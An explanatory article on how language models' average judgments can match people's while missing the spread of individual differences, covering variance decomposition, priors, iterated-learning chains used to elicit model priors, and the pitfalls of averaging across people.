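# Language models that match average human judgments but not the differences between people

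## Averages, spread and priors: the terms of the comparison

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions by producing text one piece at a time. Psychologists, survey researchers and AI developers now ask these models questions they used to ask only people, such as how likely, how fair or how long-lasting something is, and compare the models' answers with people's. A model's average answers are often close to those of a human sample, but its answers vary far less than people's. In *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine judgments, asking one model the same question repeatedly reproduced between 10% and 72% of the human variability, depending on the model.

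An invented example shows how both halves of that result can hold at once. Ten people rate how far they agree with a claim, from 0 to 100. Five say 20 and five say 80. A model rates the same claim ten times, and every answer is within a point of 50. The human and model averages are both 50, so the error between them is zero, yet each of the ten people is about 30 points away from the model.

If ten other people replace the first ten and all answer between 48 and 52, with the same average of 50, the model's unchanged answers match the average just as well as before. This time, they are also close to every person's answer. A researcher who kept only the averages could not tell the two groups apart.

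Real data contain cases of the first sort, though they are seldom as clean. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, asked 108 participants recruited in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points of ownership among people with competing claims to an object. For a shared tent, the human answers formed two groups, one centred on 51 points for the original purchaser and the other on 100. The models' common answer centred on 70, between the two. When one person had forged a sword from another's iron, however, the human groups centred on 14 and 70 points for the maker, and the models matched the larger group at 70 instead of falling between the two.

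### What goes into one answer

One can write a person's answer to a question as a sum:

answer = population mean + personal deviation + momentary noise

The population mean is a group's average answer to that question, which is 50 in both invented groups. The personal deviation is the difference between that mean and the answer a person would give on average if they could be asked many times without remembering. Momentary noise is whatever moves today's answer away from that personal average, such as mood, attention or whatever considerations came to mind. Suchecki and Florès (2026) recall in *Answering the persona, not the person* that psychological testing has long used a shorter version, in which an observed score is a true score plus error. The true score is the population mean plus the personal deviation.

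Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Between-person variance is the variance of the personal deviations, or how much different people's answers to the same question differ. Within-person variance is the variance of the momentary noise, or how much one person's answers differ when they are asked the same question again. If the noise is unrelated to the deviations, the variance of the answers in a survey that asks everyone once is the sum of the two.

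For the 20/80 group, that total is 900, since everyone is 30 points from the mean. If the five low raters would say 20 again next week and the five high raters would say 80 again, the whole 900 is between-person variance and the group contains two camps. But if all ten are torn, and each says 20 or 80 depending on their mood, everyone has the same personal average of 50, the whole 900 is within-person variance, and there are no camps. The model's 50 would then match everyone's long-run average, though nobody would give that answer on any given day. One round of questions can produce identical data in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same people again.

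One person's answers to the same question do vary. Vul and Pashler asked participants eight general-knowledge questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The mean squared error was 555 for first guesses and 508 for the average of the two. When the guesses were three weeks apart, averaging reduced the error more, from 542 to 447. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), a preregistered replication with students in Leuven, found that averaging helped whether or not the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging helps only if the errors of the two guesses partly cancel, so some of the error in each guess was momentary. It is harder to say how much, because participants were told to make their second guess different.

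A single model is one respondent, so it has no between-person variance. It does have run-to-run variance, which is how much its answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. The nearest human counterpart is within-person variance. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, likewise describe variation across runs as noise around one fixed judgment, and variation across people as real differences in interpretation.

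Runs differ because of sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines temperature as the setting that controls this randomness. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely piece, and higher settings give the others more of a chance, although the final answer may barely change. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, return an error for any value but the default.

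### Priors, and how unsure one person is

Many of the comparisons concern guesses from thin evidence, where the answer depends heavily on what the guesser expected beforehand. A prior is what a person or model expects before seeing the data of the case at hand, written as a probability distribution. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, explain the idea with a man whose present age is all that one knows about him. How long will he live? Call his total lifespan T and his present age t. Bayes's rule then gives

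p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) × p(T)

Here p(T) is the prior. Based on actuarial data, it is roughly a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16. The likelihood, p(t | T), is the chance of meeting the man at age t if he is going to live to T. If we are equally likely to meet him at any point in his life, the likelihood is 1/T when T is at least t and zero otherwise, since a man of 75 cannot have died at 70. The posterior is the probability of each lifespan given his current age. We get it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

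Griffiths and Tenenbaum take the median of the posterior as the best single guess of a man's lifespan. The guess is near 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51, because his age rules out few likely lifespans. It rises to about 85 for a man of 75 and about 101 for a man of 96.

Inductive bias, a broader concept than a prior, is any tendency of a learner to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. A prior is one way to describe it. Someone who always predicts one and a half times what they have observed has an inductive bias, though they may not have a probability distribution in mind. This rule is close to the best one for film takings, where most films earn modestly and a few earn a great deal, and it turns $40 million so far into a forecast of $60 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that the same rule fails for lifespans, because it predicts that a 10-year-old will live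 to 15 and a 75-year-old to 112.

The width of a prior is easy to confuse with the spread of answers in a group. Suppose a hundred people all hold exactly the prior just described and reason by the formula. Each of them is quite unsure, because a standard deviation of 16 years allows a wide range of ages at death. Yet when asked about the same 18-year-old man, they all give the same number, so between-person variance is zero. Suppose instead that fifty people are certain he will die at 65 and fifty are certain he will die at 85. Then the answers from the two halves of the group differ by 20 years, although no one is unsure.

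Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used surveys in which forecasters gave both a single figure for inflation or economic growth and probabilities for the range of outcomes. They called agreement among the single figures "consensus" and the width of each forecaster's distribution "uncertainty". Forecasters generally disagreed more when their individual distributions were wider. But the spread of the single figures tended to be narrower than the individual distributions, so estimating uncertainty from disagreement would have given too low a result.

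The lifespan study has the same gap. Each student predicted one man's lifespan from his current age, which was one of five values, and the students' median predictions fit the formula very closely. But one prediction doesn't show how wide a student's prior is, or whether it is the same as the group's.

A model's answer of 50 also doesn't show how confident the model is. The same number could go with probabilities concentrated near 50 or spread evenly from 0 to 100. Hedging within an answer is distinct from confidence and from variation between answers. In the ownership task, Xiao and colleagues found that models divided the points within a single answer more evenly than people did (0.788 against 0.506, where 1 is an equal split), even though the models' answers differed less from one another than people's did. The points stood for the strength of each claim, not for probabilities, so an even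 split was a judgment that ownership was shared, which can be made with complete confidence.

### Three things "humanlike" can mean

Someone who calls a model's judgments humanlike may be claiming only a mean match, which is agreement between the model's average answers and the population means over a set of questions. This agreement can be partial. Brousse and Radpour asked 108 people and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate from 1 to 5 how able a person is, given a sentence containing "even" or "only" about that person doing some task. People averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model averaged 1.41 and 5.00. A researcher who cared only about order would report a match, but the model's averages are too extreme at both ends.

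A distribution match is the stronger claim that the whole spread of the model's answers agrees with that of people's answers. In the 20/80 case, the model would have to output 20 on about half of its runs and 80 on the other half.

Or the claim may be that the model behaves like an individual person across many questions. This doesn't imply the other two claims or follow from them. A model that says 20 every time misses the mean and the spread, but it perfectly matches five of the ten people, as far as a single question can show. If the ten people also rated a second claim that contradicts the original, everyone who gave 20 to one would give 80 to the other. A model that drew 20 or 80 at random for each claim separately would match the human spread on both, but on half of its runs it would give the two contradictory claims the same rating, which none of the ten people did.

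Suchecki and Florès tested whether synthetic respondents answer like the particular people they are based on. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 with the actual participant's answers. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. The real participants' answers correlated at 0.44 with the average for their profile, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than those of the people who had it. Real answers contain momentary noise, so no copy could have reached a correlation of 1 with them.

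A model could fail that test and still resemble one person. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, collected word associations from three models and judged that one of them, Qwen, "better represents a single prototypical agent than a heterogeneous population". Qwen tended to give the responses that were common among people across cues, which is weaker evidence of likeness to one person than the phrase suggests. A person who gave the most common response to every cue would be very unusual, and quite possibly nobody in the human sample did.

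### Two traditions in psychology

Psychologists were divided over whether to study averages or differences long before language models existed. Cronbach (1957) described the split in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Experimental psychologists change the conditions and look for a change in the average response. They treat differences among people under the same condition as a nuisance, "cast into that outer darkness known as 'error variance'", and reduce them however they can, for instance by recruiting from a narrow subculture or by adding subjects until the averages are stable. Psychologists in the differential tradition, which Cronbach called correlational, study those differences. In his account, early members such as Francis Galton simply asked how much people varied, estimating the standard deviation while their colleagues estimated the central tendency.

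An experimenter can therefore treat both personal deviation and momentary noise as error, but a differential psychologist has to separate them because only the personal deviation persists from one week to the next.

Comparisons of models with people have mostly used averages, as experimenters do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is typical and warns that claims which ignore individual differences risk overstating how general the resemblance is. The average is still the right target for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether the word "even" lowers people's ratings of ability does not need to know who gave which rating.

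Deploying a model is a different kind of use. Suppose a company uses a model to settle its customers' ownership disputes. It runs one system, which usually answers each case only once. In earlier tests, the model's average answers came close to people's. But today's dispute was not among the test cases, and no one has put it to a sample of people, so no one knows the population mean or whether people would cluster around it or split into camps on either side. The model's answer may fall inside a camp, between the camps or far from everyone. How much can the company infer about that one answer from the match in averages on the earlier cases?

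## How a model's prior is measured and compared with people's

The company could say more about today's dispute if it knew the model's prior. A prior and a likelihood together determine the posterior for any data, including new data. So if the model and the people had the same prior, used the same likelihood and followed Bayes's rule, they would agree on new cases as well as old ones. Matching people's average judgments on the old cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones.

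Priors are hard to observe. A single answer does not reveal one, and asking directly often fails because people may be unable to describe what they expect and language models tend to decline questions that call for speculation. Iterated learning avoids both problems by using each answer to generate the data for the next question. Under certain assumptions, the answers eventually follow the prior distribution.

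### Why a chain of answers settles on the prior

Simon Kirby introduced iterated learning as a model of how a language changes when each generation learns it from the speech of the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed the case where every learner follows Bayes's rule. Each learner sees some data, computes the posterior probability of each hypothesis, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The learner then produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

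An invented case with two hypotheses is enough to see why. Suppose a region has two dialects, A and B, and two words, "a" and "b", for the same animal. Speakers of A say "a" 70% of the time, and speakers of B say it 40% of the time. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, hears one word from the previous learner and adopts a dialect. Bayes's rule gives the probability of adopting A after each word:

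after "a": (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.64 = 0.875

after "b": (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.667

Averaging over the words that a speaker might say gives the probability that the next learner adopts A:

from a speaker of A: 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.8125

from a speaker of B: 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.75

In the long run, moves from A to B must be as common as moves from B to A, or the shares would still be changing. If x is the share of time the chain spends at A, then x × 0.1875 = (1 − x) × 0.75, which gives x = 0.8, the same as the prior. The first speaker's choice matters only briefly. For the next learner, the chance of A is 0.75 if the first speaker uses B and 0.8125 if the first speaker uses A. For the learner after that, the chances are 0.797 and 0.801.

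The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because among the learners who hear a given word, the share who adopt A equals the share of that word's speakers who used A. For example, if 100 parallel chains have 80 current speakers of A and 20 of B, the speakers of A say "a" 56 times and "b" 24 times on average, while the speakers of B say "a" 8 times and "b" 12 times. Of the 64 learners who hear "a", 87.5%, or 56, adopt A. Of the 36 who hear "b", two-thirds, or 24, adopt A. The total at A therefore stays at 80.

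Griffiths and Kalish recognised this as a case of Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from the joint distribution of several quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the current values of the others. Here the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" broadly, to cover everything that affects how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, including memory limits and experience from other domains. A prior found in this way therefore need not be innate or consciously held.

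A chain can also show how wide a prior is. In the dialect case, all the learners have the same prior, which gives B a probability of 0.2, so a fifth of them end up at B. The spread of late answers reflects each learner's uncertainty rather than differences between learners, but only if learners draw their answers at random from the posterior.

### Learners who always choose the likelier hypothesis

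Suppose instead that every learner adopts whichever dialect is more probable. The posterior for A is 0.875 after "a" and 0.667 after "b", so the learner adopts A in either case. The chain reaches A after one step and stays there, which makes a prior of 0.8 for A look like a prior of 1. A prior of 0.7 or 0.99 would produce the same chain.

Always choosing the likelier hypothesis can also hide which hypothesis a learner favoured at the start. With a prior of 0.4 for A, the learner adopts A after "a" and B after "b". The probability of adopting A is then 0.7 after a speaker of A and 0.4 after a speaker of B, so the chain spends 4/7 of its time, or about 57%, at A, even though the learner's prior favoured B. A prior of 0.6 gives the same 57%. Griffiths and Kalish found the same thing in their own two-language example. Over a wide range of priors, the outcome depended on how far the languages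 overlapped and how noisy the speech was, and the prior made no difference.

The method therefore depends on how learners turn a posterior into an answer. To support the assumption that people draw their answers at random from the posterior, Griffiths and Kalish cited "probability matching", the robust finding that people choose options about as often as those options turn out to be right. Sampling a language model's text may not amount to drawing from its posterior, because the final answer may still hardly change from run to run.

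### Chains of people learning lines

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested the theory in 2007 on function learning, where earlier experiments had already shown which functions people favour. A student saw a horizontal bar, set the height of a vertical one, and then saw the correct height. After 50 such trials, the student did 50 test trials without feedback. The test answers served as the "correct" heights for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

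The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students each. Equal numbers of chains began with an increasing straight line, a decreasing one, a U-shaped curve and random pairings. By the ninth student, Navarro writes in the lecture slides *Cultural transmission*, the participants' biases "have overwhelmed the input". Twenty-eight chains ended on an increasing line, three ended on a decreasing line, and one had not settled.

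Eight of the 28 chains had begun on an increasing line. Of the 24 chains that began elsewhere, 20 moved to one, which is strong evidence that the students shared an inductive bias. It is much weaker evidence about a prior in the exact sense. Students who drew from a prior with most of its weight on increasing lines would produce this pattern, but so would students who usually picked their favourite function. Thirty-two chains were too few to estimate how much weight the prior gave the decreasing line. Each link in a chain was a different student, so the chains could not show whether any individual student held the prior that the group seemed to have.

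### The same method applied to GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Their software then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, following the likelihood in the earlier lifespan example, and GPT-4 answered the question again for a man of that age. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 steps, with the temperature set to 1 to match the method's assumption that the model samples its answers.

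Zhu and Griffiths changed only the prompt along the chain and kept GPT-4 fixed, because they wanted to measure the model's existing prior. By contrast, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained models on generated text over ten generations and studied how the language deteriorated.

Their tasks came from earlier experiments in which psychologists had used chains to elicit human priors. In the causal task, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 unexposed ones. It then estimated the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. If the protein activates the gene, the probability that an exposed fragment is active is

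1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, the probability that an exposed fragment is active is 0.79, so about 13 of the 16 exposed fragments would be active, compared with about 5 of the unexposed ones. The software drew new counts from GPT-4's estimates and prompted GPT-4 again. In a second version, the protein suppressed the gene.

The coin task began with the results of ten flips. GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the software used the predicted proportion to generate the next ten flips. Six other tasks covered everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, the length of poems, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two steps, but the chains for film takings needed 11 of their 12 steps.

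For the causal task alone, they tested whether the elicited prior could predict other judgments. They collected new causal judgments from GPT-4 with samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and computed what a Bayesian would answer under each of three priors. The first was flat, with all strengths equally likely. The second, called "sparse and strong", favoured simple explanations in which a single cause produces nearly all of the effect, and its one adjustable setting came from human data. The third was the prior from GPT-4's own chains. The errors below are root-mean-square deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

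| Prior | Correlation, activating protein | Error, activating protein | Correlation, suppressing protein | Error, suppressing protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| From GPT-4's chains | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Zhu and Griffiths's conclusion that they had successfully recovered GPT-4's prior. The elicited prior did best on three of the four measures, but for the activating protein it barely beat a flat prior, under which every value is equally likely, and for the suppressing protein its error was slightly larger than the flat prior's. Its typical error was around 20 points out of 100. The sparse-and-strong prior did worst on every measure, although researchers had adjusted it to match people.

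The check also compared GPT-4's judgments with the mean of each posterior. A learner that always answered with the posterior mean could have passed perfectly, even though the chains work only if the learner draws its answers at random from the posterior.

Zhu and Griffiths compared the shapes of the model's and people's priors by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. They judged the causal priors to be close and the coin priors to match, since the model's and people's coin priors were both concentrated near "always heads" and "always tails". For the everyday quantities, the most common values matched, but the overall distributions sometimes differed, most of all for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

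A model's prior can have the same mode as people's but differ in its mean and overall distribution. In the pharaoh task, the model's better knowledge made it less like people, so accuracy and human likeness can conflict even within one set of related tasks.

### Do models draw their answers at random?

The coin result seems odd because hardly anyone believes that most coins always land the same way up. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a learner without this belief can produce the same result.

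Their learner repeats the proportion it has seen. After five heads in ten flips, it predicts 50 in 100, so the next ten flips are drawn from a fair coin. If seven of those happen to be heads, it predicts 70. The proportion keeps changing in this way until all ten flips are heads or all ten are tails, after which every later flip is the same. Since the expected number of heads stays constant from step to step, the share of chains that end at "always heads" equals the share of heads at the start. Chains that begin with five heads therefore split evenly between the two extremes, producing a symmetrical U-shaped distribution.

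A learner with a completely flat prior who always reports the likeliest proportion would copy the proportion they observed. The U-shape would then be close to the opposite of the learner's prior. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from probabilities of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.5, so a pure copier could also have produced a roughly symmetrical U.

Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains at different values. If the learner draws from its posterior, the chain should end in the same distribution wherever it starts. If the learner copies, chains that start with three heads should end at "always heads" 30% of the time, and chains that start with eight should end there 80% of the time. Cui and Yu reran the coin and lifespan tasks on six models from 2024, again at temperature 1.

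On coins, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini closely followed the copier's pattern. GPT-4o ended at "always heads" from every start because it avoided predicting zero heads, so it could move away from "always tails" but not from "always heads". Google's Gemma 2 2B did the reverse. The results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did not depend on the start, but none were U-shaped. The Claude models' results centred on a fair coin, and Llama's leaned towards tails.

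GPT-4 was not among the six models, so its U-shape could be either a prior or a product of copying. But the rerun undermines any general claim that language models share the human prior for proportions, since the three models that passed the test had priors of other shapes. All six models are now old, and their results differ, so there is little reason to assume that a 2026 model would match any one of them.

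On lifespans, all the models ended in similar distributions whatever the starting age. Cui and Yu took this as a sign that the models were drawing at random, but a learner who never draws at random and always gives the median answer described earlier could produce the same result. If the chain starts at 96, this learner's first answer is 101. The next age is then about equally likely to be above or below 51, and a young age brings the answer straight back to 75, so within a few steps the starting age no longer matters.

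The resulting distribution is also badly wrong. After an answer of 75, about two-thirds of the next answers are again near 75, the rest are higher, and practically none are lower, although the prior, a bell curve centred on 75, puts half of all lifespans below 75. A chain that depends on its start shows that the learner isn't drawing its answers at random, but the test can miss a learner that always gives the same answer to the same question, because such a learner can also produce a chain that doesn't depend on its start.

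A more direct check is to repeat a single question many times and compare the spread of the answers with the posterior the chain implies. The low run-to-run variance reported in the previous section suggests that the answers may vary less than that posterior. If a model gives nearly the same lifespan each time it is asked about the same 40-year-old, the variety in its chains comes mostly from the ages the software draws.

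### Answers that fit no single prior

Even a model that does answer at random may not have a single prior. Suppose a learner in the dialect case adopts A 90% of the time after "a" and 50% of the time after "b". By Bayes's rule, the first figure implies a prior of about 0.84 for A and the second implies 0.67, so no single prior produces both. The chain still settles. The probability of A is 0.78 after a speaker of A and 0.66 after a speaker of B, so the long-run share of A is exactly 0.75 wherever the chain starts. A researcher would report a prior of 0.75, which matches neither of the priors implied by the learner's answers.

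In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) use chains in which a model repeatedly redraws one item given the others. The model's answers need not fit any joint distribution. As long as every answer has some chance of occurring, the chain still has a unique long-run distribution, which is a compromise among the model's separate answers. This suits the researchers, who want to combine scattered knowledge, but it also means that a stable result doesn't prove the model had a prior to compare with people's. A better test is whether the elicited prior predicts new answers, which is why the modest figures from GPT-4's causal judgments are important.

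Choi and colleagues also tested how well a model can draw random numbers from a distribution it is given. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, and for numbers from a standard bell curve. Single draws were badly biased. When the model wrote a long list, the overall spread was better, but each number was related to earlier ones. Redrawing the numbers in a chain largely corrected both faults, though less so in the version trained to follow instructions, which had biases of its own. The model is small, and drawing from a named distribution differs from answering an ordinary question, but the result shows that a temperature above zero does not by itself make a model's outputs faithful random draws.

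### Data that the learner misreads

Griffiths and Kalish's proof also assumes that each learner knows how the data arose. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, uses an imaginary jury to show what can happen when that assumption fails. The jurors vote in turn on one notepad, and each can read the imprint of the previous vote. From the trial evidence, every juror gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being in the right. Each also treats the previous vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time, although the previous juror heard the same trial. The jurors therefore count the trial evidence twice. Even though they are identical and draw their votes at random from their posteriors, in the long run about 67% of votes go to the plaintiff, rather than the 60% that would match their prior.

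This is relevant to the most ambitious part of Zhu and Griffiths's study, which used chains to elicit GPT-4's expectations about three future events for which no human prior was known. For superhuman AI, they told GPT-4 the year human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The software then drew a new year for human-level AI, with every year between 2024 and GPT-4's answer equally likely. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Because GPT-4's priors had resembled human ones in the earlier tasks, Zhu and Griffiths suggested that these new ones would probably resemble what people implicitly expect. The company wants to make the same inference from tested cases to an untested one.

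For lifespans, an even draw reasonably describes meeting a stranger at a random age, but for technologies it is only a convenience. A model's prior might well place human-level AI shortly before superhuman AI, and its answers would then rest on an assumption about the year in the prompt that is quite different from how the software produced it. If a model always added five years to the year it was given, its chain would settle on an average answer of 2034. That average would come from the five-year rule and the software's earliest year, 2024, not from any prior about when anything will happen.

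### Chains that pass through people with different priors

We can safely assume that every learner in a chain run on a single model has the same prior, but people in a chain usually have different priors. Navarro and colleagues found that a group with different priors often doesn't end up at the average of its members' priors.

In one simulation, each learner picked up a grammatical rule from ten sentences and produced ten more for the next learner. Some learners held a weak expectation that the rule would apply, in 67% of sentences on average, while others held a firm expectation that it would apply in only 9%. Chains of only one kind settled at that kind's average, as the theory predicts. When each link was equally likely to be either kind, the average prior was 38%, but the chain settled at 27% because the firm learners barely adjusted to what they heard while the weak ones adjusted a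 great deal. The weak learners in this mixed chain applied the rule 36% of the time, about half as often as in a chain of their own kind.

A small minority with a strong prior can pull a chain of learners away from the group's average prior. In another simulation, 95% of learners had a flat prior and 5% were almost certain of the rule. The average prior probability of the rule was about 52%, yet the chain followed the rule almost 80% of the time. When learners always chose the most likely hypothesis instead of drawing one at random, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step.

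These distortions depend on who holds the strong views. In further simulations where people's expectations varied continuously, the average shifted noticeably in only one of six populations, the one where the most extreme people were also the most confident and all leaned the same way. But in all six, beliefs within the chain varied less than priors in the population. A human prior elicited this way may therefore have roughly the right average but too little variation. A model whose narrow distribution matched that prior would be weak evidence that the model reproduces the differences between people.

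Navarro and colleagues also tried this with real answers. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked American online workers and students in Sydney who would be prime minister afterwards, offering four names, two of them retired politicians. In one version, participants divided 100% among the names. In another, they chose one name after hearing the advice of a friend who knew Australian politics but had been drinking. The researchers then built chains from the second set of answers, using each choice as the advice for the next participant.

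When asked directly, the Americans gave Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, an average probability of 23%, but a chain made up only of Americans chose him 42% of the time. Even within this one fairly uninformed group, the chain and the direct question gave very different results. Adding Australians changed the result quickly, because most Americans followed the advice and most Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever they heard. Turnbull was already the most common answer when only 10% to 20% of the chain was Australian. In a chain that was 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time, though Americans asked directly had given him 28%.

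A chain that mixes answers from several people can converge on a distribution that none of them holds, so it is a poor standard of comparison for a model. Researchers can avoid this by running each chain within one person, as in the human experiments on everyday quantities. In those experiments, each person's last answer set the range for their next question.

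## Whether a group average describes any member of the group

Even when each chain runs within one person, researchers usually combine everyone's answers in an average or a single graph. Psychologists have long asked whether the result describes any one person. They used to draw learning curves by averaging their subjects' scores trial by trial. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's 1956 warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

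Suppose ten learners are looking for a hidden rule. Each scores 0 until they find it and 1 from then on. One learner finds it on trial 1, another on trial 2, and so on up to trial 10. The average rises by 0.1 a trial, although nobody learned gradually. Ten learners who each improved by 0.1 a trial would produce the same average, but the two groups differ in their spread. On trial 5, half of the sudden learners score 0 and half score 1, a variance of 0.25, while the gradual learners all score 0.5, a variance of 0.

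Averaging can also change the shape of a curve when everyone does learn gradually. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of training for keyhole surgery, participants tied the same knot 69 times. Most individual curves fitted a single phase of improvement, but the group curves fitted two, a fast phase followed by a slow one. Differences in learning speed are enough to produce this. If half of a group removes 50% of its remaining error on every trial and the other half removes 10%, each person's rate stays constant, but the average error falls by 30% on the first trial and by only about 10% on the eleventh, because by then nearly all the remaining error belongs to the slow learners. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows mathematically that averaging exponential curves, in which the same fraction of the error disappears at every step, tends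 to produce a different kind of curve, a power function.

### Accurate medians from 350 students

The same problem arises for guesses about everyday quantities. The lifespan question described earlier was one of nine that Griffiths and Tenenbaum put to 350 students. The others included the length of a poem, given the number of a line a friend has just quoted, and the baking time of a cake already in the oven. Each student answered five questions and saw only one of five starting values for each, such as line 12 of a poem. Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the question about how long a marriage would last because 52% of the students answered "forever".

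For five of the remaining eight quantities, the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the predictions of Bayes's rule with the real-world distribution as the prior. Their answers about cakes were also close to the predictions, although real baking times follow an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes.

The students' answers about pharaohs' reigns were too high. Given the true distribution of reigns, the best prediction adds about 6.5 years to the time the pharaoh has already ruled, but the students' answers fitted an addition of about 12.4 years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum derived the larger figure from a separate group of 35 students, whose median estimate of a typical reign was 30 years. Researchers disagree about the true distribution of telephone hold times, so for those Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred the prior that would best explain the answers.

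They concluded that, for a range of everyday tasks, people hold priors that are accurately calibrated to the world. This is a claim about what individual people know. But each median summarised the predictions of roughly 25 to 40 students, and different students supplied the different points on each curve, so it was impossible to check whether any one student's predictions followed the Bayesian curve.

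### Two remembered instances per person

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied in a paper with the same title and a new subtitle, *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* They asked how little each student could know if the medians were still to come out right. Their rule, called MinK, works as follows:

1. Recall k instances of the quantity, each a random draw from the real-world distribution.
2. Discard any that are smaller than the value in the question.
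3. Answer with the smallest one left.
4. If none are left, add a fixed proportion to the value in the question. Mozer and colleagues set this proportion, g, at 30%.

Suppose three people predict the total takings of a film that has earned $40 million so far, and each can recall the totals for two other films. The first recalls $25 million and $90 million, and answers $90 million because the new film has already passed $25 million. The second recalls $60 million and $90 million, and answers $60 million. The third recalls $10 million and $25 million, both already passed, and answers $52 million, which is 30% more than the takings so far. The median of these invented answers is $60 million, exactly the Bayesian prediction, although none of the three knows much about how film takings are distributed.

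With two instances per person, MinK fitted the students' medians better than the Bayesian model in five of the eight domains, according to the journal version of the paper. An earlier conference version reported six. It also listed the errors for each domain, scaled so that always guessing the average human answer would score 1. For cakes, MinK's error was 0.15 and the Bayesian model's was 0.38. Some of the wins mean very little, such as the one for film running times, where the errors were 1.00 and 1.06 and neither model beat the constant guess.

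MinK did much worse on lifespans, with an error of 1.25 against 0.26. Someone who recalls two men will rarely recall one who lived past 96, so when the question was about a man of 96, most of the simulated students fell back on adding 30% and answered 124.8. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that people know better, and that cutting the proportion to 3% reduced the error to 0.19. But someone who knows to add 30% to a film's takings and only 3% to an old man's age already knows something about how the two distributions differ.

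Why should such a crude rule imitate Bayesian inference at all? Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ) for some constant γ. If a film has taken t so far, the posterior probability that its total will exceed some larger amount x is

(t/x)^γ

Now take a person who recalls two films that both earned more than t. The probability that the smaller of the two exceeds x is

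(t/x)^(2γ − 2)

When γ is 2, the person's answer has exactly the distribution of a random draw from the posterior. For real film takings, γ is about 1.7. The median answer would then be about 1.6 times the takings so far under MinK and 1.5 times under the Bayesian model. A researcher with a few dozen answers per question would struggle to tell the two models apart.

### Reading knowledge from the spread of answers

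Mozer and colleagues also used the variation among people as evidence. If each student relied on two instances, and different students recalled different ones, their answers should vary considerably. If MinK's simulated students had disagreed more than the real ones, that would have been evidence against the model. Mozer and colleagues did not have the spread of the individual answers, so as a proxy they used how much the median would change if the experiment were repeated with new participants. By this measure, the real students varied at least as much as the simulated ones. The results were therefore consistent with individuals having what Mozer and colleagues called "crude and impoverished internal models".

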